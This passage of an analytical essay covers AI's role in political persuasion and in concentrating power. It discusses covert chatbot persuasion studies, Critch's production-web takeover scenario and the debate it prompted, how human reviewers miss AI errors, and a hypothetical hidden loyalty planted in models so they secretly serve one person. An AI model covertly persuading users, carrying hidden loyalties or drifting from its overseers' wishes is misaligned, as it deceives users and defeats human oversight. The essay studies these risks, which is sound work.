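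These results left open whether a good human campaigner would do just as well. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000, except for the randomly recruited ones, who could earn a £10 bonus. Effects are measured against a chat about a non-political subject:

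| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. They improved only slightly, and the improvement could be due to chance.

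AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt lied to. A campaign that cares only about winning therefore has little reason to pay for accuracy, unless journalists or opponents catch the errors.

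In the fourth experiment, AI persuaded people to give away more of a £1 bonus than professional fundraisers did. Compared with a non-political chat, AI raised donations by about 21p per person and the fundraisers by about 7p. So AI can change at least one kind of behaviour as well as opinions, although giving away pennies from a bonus is easier than changing one's vote.

These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the first three experiments again after five to ten months, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. A campaign would therefore do best to hold its conversations shortly before people vote.

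### When people can ignore the message

Researchers pay participants to read long messages and reply, but campaigns can't guarantee that voters will have a conversation at all. Researchers also usually measure the effect at once, before the other side has had a chance to respond. People who sign up for surveys may be more willing to listen than those who don't. Some participants might say what they think the researchers want to hear, although that can't fully explain an effect that lasts for months.

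Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much a chatbot can change people's political views. They built a general-purpose chatbot and paid registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight more weeks. The first group kept using an ordinary chatbot. For the second, the researchers secretly told the chatbot to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The third group used the ordinary chatbot for the eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

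Eight weeks of covert persuasion changed opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation changed them by 0.36, about ten times as much. To estimate the effect on votes, the researchers treated one survey question as a ballot on a $1,500 monthly payment. The open conversation would have changed the result by 21 percentage points, and covert persuasion by about 1 point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

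One reason for the gap is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade had seen any mention of it, so the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to the platform. By the end, 40% still hadn't seen a mention. This explains only part of the gap, because even among people who did receive the arguments, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. The covert mentions were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open chat, and people who received more of them weren't more persuaded.

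Even with this restrained approach, people in the covert group were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it. An AI company that pushed harder would probably lose more users.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few people have firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects in a prominent election. But they didn't train their models to be persuasive, as a determined company could. The experiment is also a better guide to what an AI company could do secretly than to campaign texting. A voter who answers a campaign's text has chosen an openly political conversation, so the effect on that voter may be closer to what paid experiments find, but about 99% of people don't have that conversation.

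No published field experiment appears to have measured AI's effect on votes in a 2026 race. Ash, Galletta and Opocher came closer than most when they gave California voters a chatbot that answered questions about the state's 2024 ballot measures. It helped people answer more in-depth questions about the measures but had no clear effect on whether or how they said they voted. However, the chatbot was designed to inform people rather than persuade them. AI also wouldn't need to persuade many voters to match human campaigning. Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact has, on average, no persuasive effect in general elections.

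### How many votes this could change

A simple formula gives a rough idea of what AI conversations are worth to a candidate:

change in vote share = r × e × k

Here r is the share of voters who have a conversation, e is the effect on those voters' choices in percentage points, and k is the fraction of the effect that remains on election day. Suppose 10% of voters talk with the AI, it raises the candidate's support among them by 3 points, and half of that effect remains on election day. The candidate's share of the total vote then rises by 0.10 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.15 points. If all of those votes come from the opponent, the gap between the two candidates changes by twice as much, or 0.3 points.

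A shift of 0.3 points would not change the result of most races, but it could change a very close one. Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by about 0.24 points, and the Republican Dave McCormick won Pennsylvania's Senate seat in 2024 by about 0.2. A shift of that size towards the loser would have reversed either result.

A reach of 10% is very optimistic, though. With the 10,000 replies in Wisconsin and the same assumptions about persuasion, about 150 people would have switched, changing the gap by 300 votes across the state. Wisconsin has eight U.S. House districts, so a campaign of the same intensity in one district would have about 1,250 conversations and change the gap by fewer than 40 votes. The closest House race in 2024, in California's 13th district, was decided by 187 votes. To change that result, AI texting would have needed several times as many replies or a much larger effect.

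If both sides use AI, much of the effect cancels out, but neither side would gain by stopping alone. If two campaigns reach the same number of voters with equally persuasive systems, neither gains an advantage. If one reaches 10% of voters and the other 6%, the first has an advantage of 0.06 points (0.15 − 0.09). In 2026 Republicans adopted AI faster than Democrats, so any advantage probably went mostly to them, and it should shrink as Democrats catch up.

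A company that runs a popular chatbot could change an election result more than the texting campaign, even with far weaker persuasion, because it reaches many more voters. Suppose half of all voters use the chatbot regularly and it covertly moves them by 1 point on average, as in the ballot example from Velez and colleagues, counting users who never see a persuasive message. The result changes by half a point, more than three times as much as in the texting example. A rival campaign couldn't cancel this out by buying the same tool, because only the company controls the chatbot's hidden instructions. However, the 1-point estimate is very uncertain and probably too high for a well-known candidate, and outsiders could catch the company by regularly asking the chatbot the same political questions.

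For now, people don't discuss elections much with chatbots. In a national poll in May 2026, 15% of registered voters planned to get political information from them, according to Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026). But an Anthropic analysis cited by Velez and colleagues found that elections or voting came up in only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September, and about one in 10,000 included a request for advice on how to vote.

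### AI agents that coordinate their own messages

Campaigns can also try to influence voters by making an opinion look more popular than it is. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) identified at least 686 social media accounts that used language models to reply to real people's posts, usually in the voice of a conservative. The accounts posted more than 130,000 times in about six months and opposed some Republicans in primaries as well as Democrats in general elections. AI wrote the posts but did not necessarily choose the targets.

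In a simulated social network, AI agents have coordinated without a person directing them. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), Orlando, Ye and colleagues gave some agents the goal of spreading a political message and had others behave like ordinary users. The campaigning agents knew only their goal in one version, also knew who their teammates were in a second, and discussed and voted on a plan in a third. Agents that knew their teammates but didn't plan together repeated and amplified one another's posts almost as much as agents that did.

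People still set the goal. The audience consisted of AI agents, so the experiment didn't test whether real voters would have believed any of it. But it suggests that one person could start such an operation and leave it running, whereas a conventional influence campaign needs staff, any of whom might refuse an order or talk to a journalist.

### The rules

The United States has no federal law that requires campaigns to disclose their use of AI. In 2024, after someone used a fake recording of Joe Biden's voice to tell people in New Hampshire to skip the Democratic primary, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that calls with AI-generated voices are illegal unless the recipient has agreed to them. The ruling doesn't cover AI-written texts. Later that year the Federal Election Commission decided not to write a special rule for AI and said that its existing ban on fraudulently impersonating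 other candidates and parties applies to any technology.

States have done more. By May 2026, 29 of them had either banned political deepfakes (realistic fake images, videos or voices) or required campaigns to disclose them, according to Deseret News. North Dakota and California require a campaign's chatbot to identify itself in its first message. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame gaps in this patchwork of laws for the many ads that disclose nothing. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reported that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes, one because it conflicted with federal protections for online platforms and the other because it violated free speech.

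Disclosure might not make much difference to persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling a message as AI-generated didn't make it less persuasive. But with a label, voters know they are dealing with AI, and some will decide not to reply.

The European Union has stricter rules. Since October 2025, political ads there have had to carry a label naming who paid for them and which election they concern, and online advertisers may use personal data to target people only with their explicit consent. In response, Google and Meta stopped accepting political ads in the EU. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has also required chatbots to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious, and anyone who publishes a deepfake to disclose it.

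The AI Act also classes systems meant to influence how people vote as "high-risk", which brings duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has moved to delay them until December 2027. They don't apply to tools that only help organise or optimise a campaign's administration or logistics and whose output voters never see directly. A chatbot that texts voters would probably need human oversight, but an AI system that planned the candidate's schedule and divided up the staff's work might not, even if the campaign manager approved everything it proposed.

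## Why would owners and candidates hand over control?

Owners and candidates would probably hand over control one decision at a time. Each check by a person costs money and causes delay, and a rival that drops the check can act sooner. Shareholders already leave most decisions to managers, and candidates leave many to consultants. The argument's second premise is the stronger claim that once some companies and campaigns let AI decide, the others have to follow or lose.

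### The production web

Critch's March 2021 *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes how companies could hand over control to software. In the story, the software first reads a company's accounts, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers then find that it can direct their staff itself, and even settle some staff disputes. It spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at many levels, including some chief executives. Companies that automate few of their decisions fall behind.

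The most automated companies can also close deals faster, handle more negotiations at once and come up with more inventive terms. Over time they trade more with one another. Automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities form a small economy with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything if they have materials, a site, some 3D printers and electricity. This network, called the production web, can now run without input from outside companies. One member develops software that writes other software, including upgrades to the management program. Within a few years, most of the companies have replaced all their human workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

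People outside the web of companies get plenty of cheap goods, so few of them complain. But the companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without the usual paper trail. Eventually the companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out. An argument about power requires only the earlier stage, when the companies no longer depend on anyone outside the web.

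Automated firms might prefer partners that deal quickly, but that would not necessarily lead them to deal only with each other. A slow human customer with a large order is worth more than a fast customer with a small one. Automated firms would shut out slower customers mainly where delay is expensive, as in financial trading or in supply chains that reorder every hour.

### An outcome that doesn't depend on who acts

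Critch tells the story four times with different details, and every version ends in extinction. In one version, software takes over engineering before it takes over management. In another, some banks automate themselves and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and why. Countries with looser rules then attract the companies and grow faster, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. The quickest version takes little more than a year. Software organisations that trade in a new digital currency have deals with almost every major company by day 150, and later give homeowners cars and yachts so that they won't push for regulation.

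He calls a pattern like this a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it recovers when somebody interferes with part of it, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't much matter who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. To keep one friend away from the restaurant, it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than to persuade that friend to leave.

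In the production web, competition keeps companies automating. Companies with slower methods lose business, and others copy the faster methods, whoever invented them. A board that refuses to automate loses customers to a competitor, and if a court closes the leading automated company, another expands to replace it. Fixing or shutting down a single company would therefore change little.

This holds only where competition is strong. One reader, who has assigned the post to every researcher they mentor, still objected that Critch assumes much of the economy will always make the most efficient change available. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may object to automation.

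### Would a loyal AI manager let this happen?

The companies in Critch's story end up "maximizing production", which is a strange goal for businesses whose shareholders want to make money and stay alive. In the comments on the post, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that the AI systems in the story don't serve the goals of their users and owners. If so, ordinary misalignment is enough to explain the disaster, without competition between many companies.

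Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, made a similar point. He wrote that a company serving its shareholders well would also automate everything, join the trading network and produce as efficiently as it could, but would then use the proceeds as its shareholders wanted. If food and oxygen were running out, its AI would work as hard to secure them as it did to build factories. An AI chief executive that saw trouble coming would explain it to the board.

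Critch replied that the board would by then have told the AI to stop asking. In his scenario, the AI at first meets the board regularly and adjusts to its wishes. The board then decides that the meetings slow the company down and tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement, partly, Critch suggests, because of antitrust law. He thinks the main failure is in the bargaining among companies, since each AI has done roughly what its own board asked.

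Christiano disagreed. He considered an AI that keeps the board happy day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants to be a central example of misalignment. He also doubted that competition would push companies very hard. Keeping people safe and comfortable would take only a tiny part of a fast-growing economy, so those who paid for it would lose ground very slowly. In his example, people save 99% of their income on average, and someone who saves only 95% loses about half of their share of the world's wealth by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. In the simplest model, where the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the savings rate, the loss is smaller, about 31%.

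Critch agreed that supporting humans would take few resources in the long run, but he thought small advantages could add up before anyone reacted. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one, a faction that cares only about efficiency makes the culture more productive, and the other culture encourages a similar faction to keep up. Christiano asked why that faction would win, since people with other values can also invest to gain influence. He wanted a concrete case in which, say, American and Chinese manufacturers cooperate better than their countries do. Critch suggested that two monopolies might charge each other less if both benefited, but this is a weak answer because companies with any goals could make the same deal.

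Carl Shulman, who also studies risks from advanced AI, expected governments to intervene. He argued that if their AI advisers were honest, leaders would learn that they were about to die along with everyone else, and that the few countries that would need to agree have already avoided nuclear war. Critch was less confident, and put the chance that two or more cultures would race each other to extinction in this way this century at at least 10%.

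Another commenter questioned whether companies serve their shareholders even now. A company can raise its share price by polluting a shareholder's town, trapping that shareholder as a customer, or ruining a competitor whose shares they also own. An AI manager that raised the share price could therefore harm the owners even if its goals never changed.

A week later, Christiano published a similar story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who reviewed both stories for a newsletter, observed that each combines a failure of alignment with a failure of coordination. He thought neither story would be very plausible if either failure were much less severe. Critch agreed, so he and Christiano differ more over which problem researchers should work on than over what might go wrong.

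Their exchange is more useful for judging the risk of extinction than for judging who would hold power. Christiano's objection is about protecting shareholders. By his own account, a company that served them perfectly would still be fully automated, so people who own no shares would need some other way to influence it. Critch's reply explains how boards could all stop checking their AI even though none of them wants to, but the explanation holds only if checking slows a company down enough to matter. Another commenter pointed out that a check that takes a small team two days is very different from one that takes as much effort as training the system.

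### How fast automated companies could take over a sector

Suppose fully automated companies produce 1% of a sector's output. Their output grows at a rate g each year, and everyone else's grows at a rate h. The other companies start with 99 times as much output, so the automated ones reach half the sector once they have closed that 99-fold gap:

years to reach half = ln 99 / ln((1 + g) / (1 + h))

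If the other companies grow by 5% a year, the results are:

| Growth of automated companies | Years to reach half the sector | Years to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 485 | 717 |
| 10% | 99 | 146 |
| 20% | 34 | 51 |
| 50% | 13 | 19 |

At 10% growth, nobody who runs a company today would see automated companies reach half the sector, but at 50%, a manager who is now 45 would see it before retiring. The starting share matters much less than the size of the advantage. Starting with 0.1% of the sector would add about 50 years at 10% growth but only six or seven at 50%.

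The formula could overestimate how long the change would take. It assumes that the other companies keep growing, but automated companies might take their customers. If the others shrank by 5% a year while automated companies grew by 10%, automated companies would make up half the sector in 31 years. Existing companies can also convert. When a large manufacturer lets AI take over its decisions, all its output moves into the automated group at once.

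On the other hand, few companies can grow by 50% a year for long, because they run short of customers, buildings or equipment. An automated company's advantage would also shrink as rivals bought the same software. Nobody has measured how much faster a fully automated company would grow, and many of the AI-run businesses described earlier lost money and currently wouldn't grow faster than companies run by people.

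### Why campaigns might move faster

A company with slightly worse management than its rivals can survive for decades with a smaller share of the market, but a candidate with slightly fewer votes loses the whole office. Even a tiny advantage can decide a close race, and candidates can't wait several years to see whether a new method works. They also have less reason to worry about long-term problems, because most of the campaign closes down after election day.

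Suppose two candidates are evenly matched, and letting AI run a campaign raises its chance of winning from 50% to 53% if the opponent doesn't do the same. Each candidate then does better with AI whatever the other decides, because against an opponent who uses it, using it too raises the chance from 47% to 50%. If both use AI, they are back at 50% each, but neither runs their own campaign. Both might prefer to ban it, but neither could easily check that the other was keeping the agreement. Ace Parsi, the West Virginia candidate who used AI texting although he disliked AI, seems to have felt some of this pressure.

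Campaigns also copy winners. After Barack Obama won re-election in 2012 with a large data operation, the Republican National Committee reviewed its own defeat and called for much more investment in data and digital campaigning. Copying is easy because consultants move between campaigns and software companies sell the same product to many clients. But each election gives a campaign only one result, which depends on hundreds of things. A party might adopt an AI strategist because a winner used one, even if the strategist made no difference, or give up on a good system after one embarrassing defeat.

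The pressure is weaker in safe seats, where the same party wins almost regardless of how well it campaigns. Voters may also punish candidates who rely on AI, which is presumably why James Talarico labelled an ad as made by humans. Because candidates have to defend their promises in public, they will probably let AI decide where to spend money or whom to contact well before they let it choose their position on abortion.

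### Do people check what they approve?

An owner who cares only about profit should keep a human reviewer as long as

p × L > c

Here p is the chance that the reviewer stops a bad decision, L is what that decision would have cost the owner, and c is the cost of the review, including any delay. Suppose AI gets one decision in 1,000 badly wrong and the reviewer catches half of those, so p is 0.0005. If a mistake costs $10,000, reviewing each decision is worth $5, so a $10 review isn't worth doing. If a mistake costs $1 million, the review is worth $500 and the owner should keep it. Companies would therefore drop human review of routine decisions first and keep it for the largest ones.

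But L includes only the owner's losses. If a mistake costs customers or neighbours $1 million and the owner nothing, the owner has no financial reason to pay a reviewer unless the law makes the company liable.

p also depends on whether reviewers pay attention. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people reasoning puzzles with tempting wrong answers and let them consult an AI assistant. The researchers secretly controlled whether the assistant was right. In the first of three experiments, correct AI answers raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points compared with having no assistant, and wrong ones lowered it by 15. In a later experiment, people still followed wrong answers when the researchers paid them for accuracy and told them how they had done.

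Experts also defer to AI suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists were right about 80% of the time, regardless of experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. A company that relied on reviewers like these would catch far fewer mistakes than it expected.

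Evidence from real work is harder to interpret. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of the agent's requests for permission. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because most of the requests may be harmless. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5%. They had moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong. That may be a better use of their time, but it works only if they can spot the problem.

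People sometimes trust AI too little. Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight compared with their own judgment, so the predictions did not make them more accurate on average. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better than the person, adding the person tended to make the results worse. If that also holds for business decisions, owners could save money and get better decisions by removing human reviewers.

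### The case for slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that competition will lead to a rapid handover. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but over decades. Factory owners took about 40 years to get the main benefits of electric power because they had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

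Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in charge. Companies have strong commercial reasons to avoid AI that they can't control, and regulators can give them more. People can keep control without approving every action by limiting what a system has access to, monitoring it and setting it to shut down automatically when something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor think that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI in these ways.

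Early 2026 data mostly support them on speed. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their companies used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. More than 80% of companies reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year. In the growth example, automated companies with an advantage of only half a point a year would need more than 900 years to reach half the sector. However, the executives were describing companies where people use AI as a tool. A company run by AI could do much better or much worse, and AI has improved since the survey.

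Election campaigns have adopted AI much faster, as the growth of AI texting and AI-made ads in 2026 showed. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning better than their forecast, because a campaign starts almost from nothing every few years and has few old routines to reorganise. New companies have the same advantage. If AI-run companies spread quickly, it may be through start-ups that never had human managers, while large companies change slowly.

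It is less clear whether organisations will keep people in charge. In the same 2026 analysis, Anthropic estimated that people were involved in some way in 73% of the actions its customers' agents took through its programming interface, and that only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. So most companies had not yet let their agents make irreversible decisions alone. But the 73% includes actions where a person only had a chance to object, and the experiments with puzzles and mammograms suggest that many of these people would have missed a mistake.

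## Would the power go to owners, to AI suppliers or to the AI systems themselves?

Most of the power would probably go to the few people who control the votes in large companies, including the companies that make AI. Ordinary shareholders might grow richer without gaining much say. AI suppliers would have a strong hold over other companies and campaigns only if those customers had no alternatives, and at present most have some. AI systems could come to make decisions that nobody else understands, but their owners would still receive the profits unless something else went wrong.

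### Three ways for owners to gain power

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar says that power grabs, wealth and the loss of a shared understanding of events could favor whoever controls the most capable AI.

In a power grab, someone uses AI to seize control of an institution. For example, the head of an AI company could tell its systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to the one after. If the company later supplied the government and the army, their AI systems would secretly serve one person outside the government. That person might never need to order a coup, because the systems could ignore some instructions and follow others.

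Wealth could have a similar effect without any plot. AI would make most people's work less valuable and raise the returns to capital. In the most extreme version, which Tom Davidson calls "outgrowing the world", one company or country grows so much faster than the rest that it eventually produces 99% of everything. Hadshar thinks this would require a large intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster and faster.

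People could also lose track of what is happening. Technology might change too fast for anyone to follow, those with the best models might understand events much better than everyone else, or powerful people might deliberately confuse the public. Hadshar worries about journalists and judges as well as voters, because she expects them to need AI to sort through the information. She concedes that this could turn out fine, since AI also makes it easier to check facts.

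80,000 Hours expects seizures of power, concentrated wealth and public confusion to reinforce one another. Someone who seizes an institution can use it to get rich and control information, a rich person can buy political influence, and a confused public is slower to stop either of them. Hadshar is most worried about combinations of the three, and less about any one alone.

### Turning money into labour

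A billionaire who wants a lot of work done today has to find people with the right skills who are willing to do it. Those people have to work together, which gets harder as an organisation grows, and it takes about 20 years to raise a new worker. Hadshar argues that AI removes these limits. An owner can pay for more copies of a system, have them do work that many people would refuse, and spend the profits on still more copies, limited mainly by computing power.

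The same could happen in politics. A campaign that relies on volunteers needs a candidate whom some people like enough to give up their weekends. With AI, a rich donor could pay for as many messages as those volunteers would send, without persuading anyone to help.

Today's agents don't coordinate as well as the argument requires. Vendo, for example, lost track of its orders for the Fortune conference. A thousand copies of such a system would probably make a thousand times as many mistakes, although agents may improve quickly.

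Even with perfect agents, the loop from money to labour and back would not concentrate wealth by itself. Suppose the wealth of the rich grows at a rate a each year and everyone else's grows at a rate b. If R is the share that the rich hold, then after t years

R(t) / (1 − R(t)) = R(0) / (1 − R(0)) × ((1 + a) / (1 + b))^t

If the wealth of the top 1% and of everyone else grows at the same rate, everyone gets richer and the shares stay the same. *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026) reports that the top 1%'s share is the highest in Federal Reserve records going back to 1989. If their wealth grew by 10% a year and everyone else's by 5%, they would hold half of all household wealth in about 16 years and 90% in about 63. If theirs grew by only 6% and everyone else's still by 5%, reaching half would take about 77 years.

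So the argument depends on rich people getting a better return on their savings. Hadshar expects this partly because they may have access to models that the public never gets. People without savings would get no return and would also lose their wages. But returns would probably fall as AI labour became plentiful, because a company gains much less from its millionth AI lawyer than from its first.

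### How much political power can money buy?

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the population as a whole. He warns that if that need disappears, a small group could effectively control government policy through its wealth, and ordinary citizens would have no economic leverage to resist.

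Amodei uses John D. Rockefeller's fortune, which was worth about 2% of US GDP, as a comparison. The equivalent today would be $600 billion, and Elon Musk already had about $700 billion when Amodei wrote. Amodei imagines AI companies, chip makers and perhaps the companies that build on them earning $3 trillion a year and being worth $30 trillion, with some personal fortunes well into the trillions. If $30 trillion is their combined value, someone would have to own more than 3% of the whole group to have even $1 trillion.

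Amodei thinks the link between this wealth and politics is already causing trouble. Data centres account for so much of US economic growth that the government has a strong interest in the success of the companies that build them. He thinks this has made the government hostile to AI regulation and technology companies reluctant to criticise the government. He runs one of the companies that would profit, so his warning is not just a defence against competitors' wealth, but he may want his own company to look like the responsible one.

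Rockefeller's story also gives a reason to doubt Amodei's argument. Rockefeller was the richest man in the country, but he could not stop the Supreme Court from ordering the break-up of his company, Standard Oil, in 1911, or the United States from introducing a permanent federal income tax in 1913. The break-up did, however, make him even richer. Very rich people also compete and often want different policies. Amodei could reply that Rockefeller still needed many thousands of workers, and that the government's revenue did not depend on oil. His argument is therefore much stronger for a fully automated economy than for one that merely has a few trillionaires.

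### What AI suppliers could do to their customers

Most companies and campaigns that use AI rent it from a few developers. Each developer sets the price, decides what its model will refuse to do, and can change the model or end the contract. Losing the model would be a nuisance for a company that only uses it to draft emails, but it could halt a company that the model runs.

This has already happened on a small scale. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the coding-tool company Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude models with less than a week's notice. The cutoff hurt Windsurf, but it had alternatives and stayed in business by offering other models and getting Claude through other providers.

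The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho suggests in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) that leading AI companies could launch "the equivalent of national strikes on countries" by withholding software that a country depends on, and could punish individual companies in the same way. He presents this outcome as unlikely but catastrophic, and says it depends on how hard it is for competitors to catch up with the leaders.

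A supplier could also influence its customers without cutting them off. 80,000 Hours imagines a company, Apex AI, that provides the AI advisers for a powerful government council. Apex plans to merge with a rival, which would give the merged company 60% of the computing power used for American AI. The president proposes to block the merger, and the council's economic models then predict disaster if it fails. Citizens' own AI advisers, which mostly come from the same two companies, also argue for the merger when asked. This works because nobody has an equally good adviser from another supplier.

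Suppliers might try to create that situation. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* examines exclusive contracts and tying, where a company sells one product only to customers who also take another. For example, a cloud provider could offer its cheapest computing power only to customers who used its own model.

### Is AI a natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly is a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two. If C is the cost of production and the total quantity Q consists of two parts, Q1 and Q2, then

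C(Q) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)

Law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI may fit this description. Training a leading model is very expensive, but answering one more question costs little. The developer of a popular model also collects more data from users, which could help it improve the model and attract still more users.

Goldstein and Salib (2026) disagree in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. They argue that whether AI is a natural monopoly depends on the cost of training compared with the size of the market. They put the cost of training GPT-5 at perhaps $1 billion, while OpenAI expected more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025. A market like that has room for several companies.

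Catching up is also much cheaper than leading. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months, so a model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $125 million in two years. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported that it trained its V3 model for just over $5 million, and V3 was far better than GPT-4, which had cost more than $100 million. The $5 million excludes the research that made such cheap training possible. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure also excludes research, and that anyone can now copy DeepSeek's methods.

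They don't think user data will protect the leaders either. Developers now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. This depends more on good problems and good ways of checking the answers than on having many users. Customers also have different tastes, and some will pay for two models because one is better at mathematics and the other at writing code.

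Goldstein and Salib's case is convincing for prices. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (small pieces of text) for its o3 model and $1.25 for GPT-5, the better model that replaced it in 2025. But low prices don't prevent suppliers from having political power. Goldstein and Salib describe a scenario where the world economy grows by 10% a year until 2045, when four AI companies have automated about 6% of it and each takes in $10 trillion a year. Competition keeps their profit margins near 1%, so each earns about $100 billion, which is modest in an economy of $672 trillion. Goldstein and Salib still call these companies "immensely powerful", because so much of the economy runs on their systems.

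Goldstein and Salib disagree with Hadshar most about whether rivals will stay close behind the leaders. Goldstein and Salib expect rivals to remain about six months behind indefinitely, because each further improvement takes a much larger increase in computing power. Hadshar expects larger gaps, especially if AI takes over AI research, since a leader could then make several years' worth of progress in those six months. A six-month-old model would be good enough for most shops and offices, but in a close election or on a trading desk, being slightly behind could mean losing.

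### Models that anyone can download

DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies publish many of their models' weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds. Anyone with enough computing power can download them and run the model. American companies use these models too. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service because it was good, fast and cheap.

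These models can also run simple simulated businesses. GLM-5, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, was one of the three best performers in YC-Bench. An owner who had downloaded it would not have to worry about the developer raising the price or ending the contract, because the developer can't take back the copy.

Suppliers have much less power over customers who run their own copies of a published model, but these customers still depend on others. If the developer trained a political slant or a hidden loyalty into the model, every copy has it. The developer can also stop publishing new versions, and after a few years the old ones might no longer be competitive. Customers also need chips or a cloud provider.

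Goldstein and Salib leave chips and cloud computing out of their analysis, but they agree that these markets are more concentrated than the market for models. AI companies also buy chips and cloud computing. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, report that Anthropic has committed to $417 billion in future leases for computing power and infrastructure. If many good models remain available, the companies that own the chips and data centres could have more power over AI-run businesses than the companies that make the models.

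### Decisions that owners can't follow

Owners could also lose power to the AI systems themselves. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, an essay on the blog thezvi, argues that people would voluntarily keep giving AI systems more power, even if each system were aligned with its user, until the systems controlled the future and most of its resources.

Suppose AI makes 10,000 decisions a day for a company and the owner reads 50 of them. If 1% of the decisions go against the owner's interests, the owner has a 39% chance of reading at least one of those. If the owner recognises only one in ten of the bad decisions they read, the chance of catching any on a given day falls to about 5%. Over 250 working days, about 25,000 bad decisions would take effect, and the owner would spot about 12, which could easily pass for ordinary mistakes.

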